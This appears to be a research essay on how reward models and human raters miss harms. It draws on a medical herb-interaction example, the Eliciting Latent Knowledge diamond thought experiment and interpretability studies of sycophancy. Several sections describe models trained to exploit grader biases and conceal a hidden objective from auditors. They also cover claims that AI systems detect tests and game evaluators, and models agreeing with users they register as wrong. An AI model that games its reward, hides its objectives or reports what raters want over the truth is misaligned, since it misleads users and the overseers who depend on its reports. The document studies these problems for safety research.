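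The five models also scored wrong answers higher when the writer sounded sure of them. When a correct answer began by admitting uncertainty, the models' accuracy in identifying it fell by 22.6% on average. This is a problem in medical advice, where a careful reply often has to admit that it lacks information about the patient. All these questions had known answers, so the tests can't show how the models score answers involving harms that nobody has documented.

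### A model trained to exploit its grader

A model might pick up particular habits that its grader rewards, and it might also learn about the grader's weaknesses in general. Anthropic researchers deliberately built a model that did both for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025). They made up 52 biases that reward models might have, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate or penalising replies that tell the user to see a doctor. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents that presented these biases as real, and then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them.

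The model began to exploit the other five biases as well, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so. It also exploited new biases that it first read about in a news article in the prompt. Versions that hadn't read the invented documents did this much less, so the model was using what it had learned about reward models.

Marks and colleagues also trained the model to hide what it was doing, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its answers, and it failed. Raters have even less information than the fourth team, since they usually see only a reply or two.

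Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, got a similar result with Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on pairs of high- and low-reward replies, and it too exploited biases they had left out of the training. When they trained the model only to imitate the high-reward replies, the behaviour didn't extend to the left-out biases.

Both experiments show that a model with information about its grader can use that information in cases outside its training. Researchers induced the behaviour deliberately, so the experiments don't show that ordinary RLHF produces models like these. Real models are, however, trained on a great deal of text about reward models, including papers that list their biases.

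Paul Christiano thinks something of this kind is already happening. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he worried that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game their grading. He added that AI systems can detect when they are being tested and already adjust to what the evaluator seems to want, according to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026). *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his view that the risk of an AI takeover within three years is high. The research on reward models supports Christiano's premise that a model can score highly without producing a good result. His forecast also depends on how capable models become and what they do with their capabilities, which none of these experiments measured.

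### Stopping earlier and collecting better verdicts

The standard objective already includes the oldest remedy, a penalty for moving the model away from its starting point. In the herbal example, a developer who kept the pressure below 1 would get most of the benefit of training with little of the damage.

It is hard to know where to stop optimising. Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they had the gold model's scores. A developer worried about missed harms has only the raters' scores, which rise throughout. To find the point where harm is lowest, the developer would need evidence about patients. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold score a model could reach at a given distance from the original, though they caution that this may depend on their settings.

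A limit on distance also fails to distinguish good changes from bad ones. Gao and colleagues point out that a small, well-aimed change can alter a model's behaviour substantially while using little of the permitted distance. In the herbal example, the rise from 12% harm to 77% requires a KL divergence of about 2.5, compared with about 10 in Gao and colleagues' largest best-of-*N* experiment.

Better data would address the cause. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend more representative annotators, and suggest that developers check and reweight their data so that the preference for agreement isn't concentrated where users need correcting. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate replies to their own prompts produce more sycophantic rewards than independent raters, because people with a misconception tend to favour replies that share it. If so, developers could reduce the problem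 by using independent raters.

In the herb example, the raters need to include enough people who know about the interaction. Suppose pharmacists score the missed harms at −2, other raters score them at +1, and the reward is the average. If a third of the raters are pharmacists, the average is 0 and the missed harms no longer spread. If only a tenth are, the average is 0.7 and missed harms still reach about 43% of replies at a pressure of 5.

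### Penalties and written principles

A developer can also subtract something from the reward when a reply has a known fault. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty for agreeing with a false belief that stops training from making such agreement more common. For a given prompt it is

$$\lambda^{*}=\max\left\{0,\;\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\},$$

where *m*₁ is the average of *e*^(β*r*) among the original model's agreeing replies and *m*₀ is the same average among its correcting ones. Of all the policies that meet this condition, the penalty produces the one closest to the result of ordinary RLHF. They didn't test it in training.

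In the herbal example, the formula gives a penalty on harm of about 0.40 at a pressure of 3, which brings total harm back from 31% to 12%. This is no better than before training, and nearly all of the remaining harm would be the kind raters miss. To apply the penalty, the developer would need a detector that recognises these missed harms. Agreement is easier to detect because it is usually visible in the text, although Shapira and colleagues warn that a model under training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Punishing visible harms more severely wouldn't help. If they scored −10 instead of −2, total harm at a pressure of 5 would still be 77%.

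A penalty may also replace one fault with another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a penalty for long replies. Its replies became shorter, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, training left confidence and accuracy unchanged.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of test replies can't show whether correcting a reward model fixed a problem or moved it elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true reward of every reply. The tester also has to examine what a model produces after optimisation against the corrected reward, and measure several possible faults at once. None of the 30 published remedies they reviewed came with the evidence needed to show it had worked.

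Sycophancy is especially hard to remove. Fein and colleagues looked for patterns in the reward models' internal activity that corresponded to particular biases, and deleted those patterns. This reduced the bias against hedged answers and the biases related to length, with little loss of overall accuracy. But they couldn't reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing some other problem.

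Written principles make it easier to see what a reward encourages. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Claude's constitution into 329 criteria, such as whether a reply overstates its certainty. They asked AI models to rank replies by how well they followed the constitution, then used the rankings to estimate a weight for each criterion. The resulting reward still favoured sycophancy, although the constitution discourages it. Because sycophancy had its own weight, the researchers could find the problem and change the weight. Models trained on the corrected reward were much less influenced by users' stated opinions, including on topics left out of the training.

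One test for sycophancy didn't require the grader to know who was right. The grader compared a reply with fresh replies to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and looked for changes in substance. This would detect a chatbot that called a herb safe only because the user hoped it was, but not one that recommends the herb to everyone.

Well-meant principles can also reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the instructions treated agreement as part of the value. For example, those for supportiveness had the judge reward replies that "validate their views". The researchers then trained a small Llama model with each set of instructions, and another with instructions favouring the opposite value.

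After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for their opposites. The gap had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked 20 values that seemed likely to produce it. Twenty values chosen at random had effects in both directions.

Gaebler and colleagues required that a grader be able to score each criterion consistently from the information available to it. "Causes a clot three weeks later" would not meet this requirement, but "Recommends a remedy without asking about other medicines" would, and it would count against the St John's wort reply.

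## Whether a model learns harm or learns the rater's verdict

A grader that sees only a reply can't take into account a clot that forms three weeks later. But a current model very likely represents the fact that St John's wort weakens warfarin, so a developer could ask the model whether the reply is harmful. How far she should trust the answer depends on whether the model learned from raters' verdicts to recognise harm or to predict what raters call harmful.

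### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with doors and traps operated by an AI system. The system predicts what the vault's camera would show after each sequence of actions it could take. People rate some of these predicted videos, a model learns to predict their ratings, and the system carries out the actions whose video has the best predicted rating.

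Many of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. The system might therefore choose a sequence in which a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera, which makes the video look perfect.

To predict the video correctly, the system has to account for the screen, so information about the theft must be somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a *reporter*, a component that reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The obvious way to train the reporter is on simple cases where people are sure what happened, in the hope that it also answers honestly in complicated ones.

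Two different reporters would score perfectly in this training. A *direct translator* puts what the system has inferred about the diamond into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person who watched the predicted video would believe, and gives that as its answer. *ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center, which devised the thought experiment, compares their answers when the camera shows the diamond in its place.

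| What really happens | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | Yes | Yes |
| A thief hacks the camera and takes the diamond | Yes | No |

Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious whether training would produce the human simulator or the direct translator, and they look for a method that would produce the direct translator even in the worst case. In early 2022 the center invited other people to try. It received 197 proposals and gave prizes to 32, but it could still imagine situations in which the main approaches would fail.

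### The same argument about harm

Now suppose the question is "Is this reply harmful?" and the training answers are raters' verdicts. The argument then runs as follows:

1. On replies that raters judge correctly, "say what is harmful" and "say what raters would call harmful" give the same answers.
2. On replies that raters misjudge, only "say what raters would call harmful" matches the training data.
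3. Once people are using the model, it will meet replies whose harm raters would miss, and there the two rules give different answers.
4. So a close fit to the raters' verdicts doesn't show that the model learned to recognise harm.

The first premise is true by definition, and the cases of the maths tutor and the dermatologists make the third hard to doubt. The second makes the problem worse for harm than for the diamond. Christiano and colleagues mostly set mistaken labels aside, because they think developers have promising ways to reduce them and because the human simulator would be dangerous even if every label were correct. A developer who collects verdicts on harm can't set mistaken labels aside, because a rater who misses a harm gives a mistaken label.

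Quine's example of creatures with hearts and creatures with kidneys shows why agreement on past cases isn't enough to tell what someone has learned. Suppose a student learns to sort animals from a thousand examples, each with both organs or neither. Even if she gets every one right, her teacher can't tell which organ she is looking for. More examples of the same kind wouldn't help, so the teacher needs to test her on an animal with a heart and no kidneys.

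To test whether a model has learned harm rather than her raters' verdicts, the developer needs replies that she knows are harmful but that her raters approve. The St John's wort reply would work, since pharmacists can tell her it is harmful. If a model trained on general raters' verdicts still classifies it as harmful, the model isn't simulating those raters. But it may be simulating a pharmacist, since its training data includes a lot of writing by pharmacists.

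Christiano and colleagues face the same difficulty. They imagine a person who operates the vault, tampers with the camera in a way that fools onlookers, and then labels the result herself. A reporter that simulates an ordinary onlooker would get these cases wrong. A reporter that simulates an onlooker who checks for every trick a person could think of would get them right, but would still miss tricks that no person could think of.

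In the warfarin case, simulating a pharmacist would be much better than simulating a general rater. But a model that simulates an expert would still miss harms that no expert knows about, such as those of encainide in 1987.

One of the prize-winning proposals suggests another test. A thief raises a screen in front of the camera in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it goes up between two frames and leaves no trace on the video. The diamond disappears every time. The direct translator keeps reporting the theft, while the human simulator suddenly changes its answer once the screen goes up too fast to see. The center explains that training a reporter to avoid sudden changes might fail, because the system's internal state could also change abruptly. But a developer could still use the idea for testing, by writing a series of replies that give the same dangerous advice less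 and less obviously and checking whether the model stops objecting at the point where raters do.

### Which rule is simpler

When two rules fit the data equally well, training may still favour one of them. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, so which rule a model learns may depend on whether translating or simulating is simpler.

Christiano and colleagues argue that the direct translator could end up more complex than the human simulator, even though it needs only a dictionary that maps parts of the system's internal state to "diamond" and "room", while the simulator needs a whole model of how people draw conclusions from what they see. The simulator's size depends only on how complicated people are, but the dictionary can grow without any obvious limit as the system's way of representing the world gets further from ours. A system that represents the world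 as rigid objects is easy to translate. One that represents it as molecules, atoms or fields would need a longer dictionary at each step.

One example is set in Conway's Game of Life, where simple rules turn cells in a grid on and off. The system tracks every cell, while people in this world see only larger objects and know roughly how they behave. The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, but the simulator has to store only how the objects behave, so the simulator is shorter if the objects are large enough.

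A language model may not have to build a simulator from scratch. It already contains much of what a simulator needs, because it has learned to predict human writing, which includes many opinions about what is harmful. Christiano and colleagues accept that this kind of reuse is likely, but they think the problem would be just as hard without it.

The translator may also be faster, because it can look up a result the system has already computed, while the simulator has to work through a person's reasoning. But sometimes it is quicker to find out what people will believe than what is true. Suppose a thief first makes sure that the camera will always show the diamond, and only then decides whether to steal it. Anyone following these events knows what the guards will believe before knowing what happens to the diamond. Similarly, a model can predict approval of the St John's wort reply from its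 friendly tone and lack of anything alarming, without working out what the herb does to warfarin.

Mistaken verdicts can outweigh a difference in simplicity. A standard way to compare two rules is to add the length of each rule, in bits, to the number of bits needed to correct its mistakes. Let *K*<sub>T</sub> be the length of the translator and *K*<sub>S</sub> the length of the simulator. Suppose that raters label *n* replies and misjudge a share ε of them in a way the simulator can predict exactly. The totals are

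$$K_T+n\,H(\varepsilon)\quad\text{for the translator and}\quad K_S\quad\text{for the simulator},$$

$$H(\varepsilon)=-\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon-(1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon).$$

With 10,000 labels and a 2% error rate, the corrections take about 1,400 bits, so the translator is favored only if it is at least that much shorter than the simulator. With a million labels, it must be about 141,000 bits shorter. Training doesn't literally do this calculation, but the calculation illustrates why collecting more verdicts of the same kind can favor the simulator.

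The result changes if the raters' mistakes are random slips. The simulator can't predict those either, so both rules need the same corrections, and training favors the shorter rule. If that is the translator, training on such verdicts could produce a model more accurate than the raters.

Something like this happens in weak-to-strong generalisation, where researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's labels. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) summarises experiments from 2023 in which the strong models corrected some of their teachers' mistakes without seeing the right answers. They did so more reliably after extra training on related unlabelled material, presumably because this made the relevant concept easier to pick up.

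The strong models also copied some of the mistakes. Harris and colleagues suggest that systematic errors are most likely to survive, because one simple rule, such as agreeing with the user, can account for many labels. The general raters' mistake about the herb is systematic in this sense, since the short rule "approve friendly advice about natural remedies" would predict it.

Christiano and colleagues describe several ways to make training more tolerant of mistakes. If a reporter could learn from only 10,000 examples, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be harmless. Developers could also penalise only answers that people confidently judge wrong, use an AI critic to point out what a labeller might have overlooked, or recheck the few labels that have an unusually large effect on the result. Penalising only answers that people confidently reject wouldn't help with the herb, because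 the raters who approve it are quite confident in their verdict.

### Natural concepts and noisy labels

*Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) makes a more hopeful argument, which starts with the example of trees. A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains all the information about its trees, but nothing in it marks where a tree begins or ends. Yet neural networks trained on images often contain a single neuron, or a simple combination of neurons, that responds to trees, although nobody programmed them to form the concept.

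Wentworth explains this by calling "tree" a *natural abstraction*, a summary of the information about a thing that still matters at a distance from it. The exact position of each molecule in the trunk makes no predictable difference to anything on the other side of the forest, so a system with limited capacity is better off discarding it and keeping the summary. He thinks human values may be similar, and gives about a 70% chance that networks trained only on prediction will learn a simple representation of them.

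If so, later training on people's feedback might not have to teach the model what people value. The model could score well by using the representation it already has, which would be easier than learning from scratch how the feedback came about. Wentworth describes such a system as using human values "as a proxy for our proxy". A model trained on raters' verdicts would then end up judging by harm, because it already has a concept of harm that predicts the verdicts fairly well.

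He doesn't think this is likely. The feedback has to be good enough to point to the right concept, but too noisy for the model to discover that it could do even better by modelling how people produce the feedback. He says there may be no feedback that meets both conditions. He gives this step a 10 to 20% chance of working if the first one does, and the whole path about a 10% chance. These are one person's guesses from before ChatGPT existed.

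The calculation with bits shows how quickly a model could shift from learning harm to learning the rater's verdict, since every predictable mistake is evidence about how the labels were made. "What people call harmful" is probably also a natural concept. It helps to predict complaints, lawsuits, newspaper stories and many conversations, so a model trained on human writing is likely to represent it whether or not it represents harm. If the model already has both concepts, training on raters' verdicts will favour the one that matches those verdicts better.

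"Harmful" may also be a less natural concept than "tree". If Bradley is right that it is a jumble of several notions, a model could have clear representations of clots, pain and lost opportunities without one for harm in general. Christiano and colleagues consider only plain questions about the world, where it is clear what an honest answer would be. "Will she have a clot?" is such a question. Answering "Is the reply harmful, all things considered?" also requires weighing the clot against an improvement in mood, and it is less clear what a direct translator would translate.

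### Four claims that are easy to run together

None of these arguments is an observation of an actual model. Several of the findings about raters and reward models support different claims, though they may look like such observations.

| Claim | What would show it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' verdicts contain errors | Comparing the verdicts with the facts | Strong |
| Reward models reproduce the errors | Comparing their scores with known answers | Strong for factual questions |
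| Trained models exploit the errors | Comparing a model before and after training | Good in some experiments |
| A model represents the truth but reports the verdict | Finding the truth inside the model when it gives the wrong answer | Mixed |

A reward model is built to predict raters' verdicts, so it is working as designed when it copies their errors. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found in 2023 that Claude 2's reward model sometimes preferred a persuasive falsehood to a correction. This shows what selection with that model would favour, but not whether a chatbot trained with it would represent the truth and withhold it.

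A model can also exploit raters' mistakes without representing the truth. The robot hand that seemed to grasp a ball didn't need to represent where the ball was relative to its fingers. Lang and colleagues proved which behaviour training favours when raters see only part of what happens, and their theorem holds regardless of what goes on inside the system.

OpenAI's monitor for o1 came closer, because it checked for answers that contradicted the model's written reasoning. But a model can represent facts it never writes down, so some researchers have looked at its internal activity instead.

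### What sycophantic models represent

Sycophancy is a convenient test case because researchers can ask questions with known answers and add a user's mistaken opinion. If the model switches to the user's answer, they can search the model's internals for the correct one.

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models with around 7 billion parameters multiple-choice exam questions, together with a wrong opinion from the user such as "I believe the right answer is B". On average the models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and for two of the models the researchers worked out which answer the model would have given if it had stopped after each layer.

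When the user gave no opinion, Llama-3.1-8B developed a clear preference for the correct answer between about the sixteenth and nineteenth layers. When the user gave a wrong opinion, it didn't develop a strong preference for the correct answer at any layer. Despite the paper's title, the model seems to have failed to find the correct answer, rather than found it and overridden it.

This method misses an answer until the model has put it into a form ready for output. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) therefore added a causal test in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after hearing the user's opinion. They then copied internal activity from the run without the opinion into the run with it, one piece at a time, to see which pieces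 restored the correct answer.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the user's opinion began to have an effect around the twelfth layer, several layers before the model retrieved an answer. A small set of early attention heads carried the opinion. Later heads retrieved the answer, but when the user had given an opinion, they retrieved the user's answer instead of the correct one. Switching off a few of the early heads removed most of the sycophancy and hardly affected the model's accuracy on questions without an opinion. In the other two models, more heads carried the opinion.

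So the model could still have retrieved the correct answer, but the opinion seems to have made it look in the wrong place. If so, the model wasn't concealing the correct answer, because it hadn't retrieved it.

Chen and colleagues found a different pattern when the user only expressed doubt, for instance by asking "Are you sure?" after a correct answer. Several heads then carried the correct answer, apparently to suppress it. This is closer to a model that represents the truth but reports something else. But the model had already given the correct answer earlier in the conversation, so these heads may have represented it as the earlier answer rather than as the true one.

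Pandey (2026) makes the strongest claim, in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*. Pandey tested twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, looking for the attention heads whose activity differed most between true and false statements, and separately for those that differed most between prompts where a user's opinion was right and prompts where it was wrong. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads were the same, depending on the model. Pandey concludes that the models detect a user's error with the same mechanism they use for any false statement, and then agree with the user anyway.

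Switching off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of agreement with wrong opinions from 28% to 81%, but barely changed its accuracy in judging isolated statements, which went from 69% to 70%. The heads therefore seem to help the model resist a mistaken user. A newer version of Llama's 70-billion-parameter model agreed with wrong opinions 3.5% of the time, compared with 39% for its predecessor, but the shared heads largely remained. Training seems to have changed how the model used the signal without removing it.

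This is good evidence that the models carry a signal that something is wrong with the user's opinion, but weaker evidence that they carry it when they agree with that opinion. The main comparison averages over prompts with wrong opinions, whether or not the model agreed, and Gemma-2-2B did not agree in most cases. One of the other models scored 50% on isolated statements both before and after Pandey switched off its shared heads. Guessing would also score 50% if half of the statements were true, so the unchanged score is little evidence of whether the model could tell true statements from false ones.

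Registering an error also differs from representing the right answer. A person may sense that Sydney isn't the capital of Australia without being able to think of Canberra. Similarly, a model could have a signal that the user is wrong without having retrieved the answer it would otherwise have given, which may explain how Pandey's results fit with those of Wang and colleagues.

*BASIL* (2025) points out that a user's opinion can be evidence, so a model that changes its answer may not be concealing anything. Suppose a model gives answer D a 50% chance and answer B a 30% chance, and a user says B. If users are three times as likely to say B when B is right as when D is right, the odds shift from 5:3 in favour of D to 9:5 in favour of B, and the model should switch. But Wang and colleagues found that it made almost no difference whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert. A model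 weighing evidence sensibly should give the expert's opinion more weight.

Other studies establish less. In *BrokenMath* (2025), a small model tried to prove false theorems when asked to. When asked to disprove the same theorems, it tried to do so in 97.7% of cases. Its behaviour followed the request, which leaves open what it represented about the theorems. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) studied models that reason in writing before they answer, and could estimate from their internal activity how far they leaned towards the user's wrong answer. In some of the models, the written reasoning alone predicted whether the model would give in about as well as the internal activity did, except when the model leaned strongly.

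It is also unclear whether these findings about facts carry over to judgments of harm, which often involve values. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, trained simple detectors to recognise when a model had given in to a user. In Gemma-3-12B, a detector trained on factual disputes also worked well on disputes about opinions. In Llama-3.1-8B, one trained the same way scored 0.91 on facts but 0.61 on opinions, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Pandey likewise found that agreement about opinions used some of the same heads but a different pattern of activity.

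All these models are much smaller than the leading ones, and most are old. The questions had short, known answers. No one has yet done the equivalent for harm, which would mean finding a model that approves a reply such as the one about St John's wort and checking whether it represents the clot when it does.

### Telling the model who is judging

Harris and colleagues propose Evaluation-Conditioned Training as a way to use what a model represents even if its judges are unreliable. Each training example comes with a description of the judge, including the judge's reliability. When people later use the model, the developer tells it that the judge is excellent, better than any described in training.

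They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, using one-digit addition. A simulated user proposes an answer to a sum, and the model labels it correct or incorrect. Rejecting a wrong answer earns a reward of 1, and accepting it earns *s*, the judge's "suggestibility", which ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 in training. Accepting a wrong answer therefore earns more only when *s* is above 1. If the values of *s* are evenly spread, a model without access to *s* earns the same on average either way, so the reward gives it no reason to stop agreeing.

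The researchers trained the model nine times with no description of the judge, nine times with correct descriptions, and nine times with randomly shuffled ones. They then told the model that the judge had a suggestibility of 0%.

| Training | False agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No description of the judge | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled descriptions | 47.6% | 48.4% |
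| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The average for correct descriptions combines two different outcomes. Six of the nine runs learned to adjust to the judge, and their false agreement fell to about 10%. The other three remained sycophantic, with false agreement staying at about 45%. The runs differed only in their random starting conditions, so a developer couldn't know in advance which outcome she would get.

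In another experiment, they trained a model on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asked it for unbiased ones. It was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without the labels. The original model, which hadn't seen the slanted articles, was even-handed 82.0% of the time, so the labels prevented only part of the drop.

The addition experiment comes close to deliberately building a human simulator. In the successful runs, the same model rejects a wrong sum if it expects a strict judge and is more willing to accept it if it expects a suggestible one, so it can evidently tell that the sum is wrong. The experiment shows that a reward can produce such a model and that a developer may be able to benefit from the resulting behaviour, though it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such models.

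The developer's advantage depends on knowing how her judges go wrong. Harris and colleagues chose the value of *s* themselves, and for half of its range the reward already favoured the truth. With real raters, a developer could label some verdicts "no medical training" and others "pharmacist", then ask the model to answer for a judge who knows everything that will happen to the patient. The model might use its own representation of drug interactions and object to a reply that every rater approved, or it might say what people would expect such a judge to say. Both methods would give the same answer for St John's wort and warfarin, because that interaction is well known, but their answers could differ for a herb whose dangers nobody has documented. The developer would then have to track what happened to patients to find out which method the model was using.
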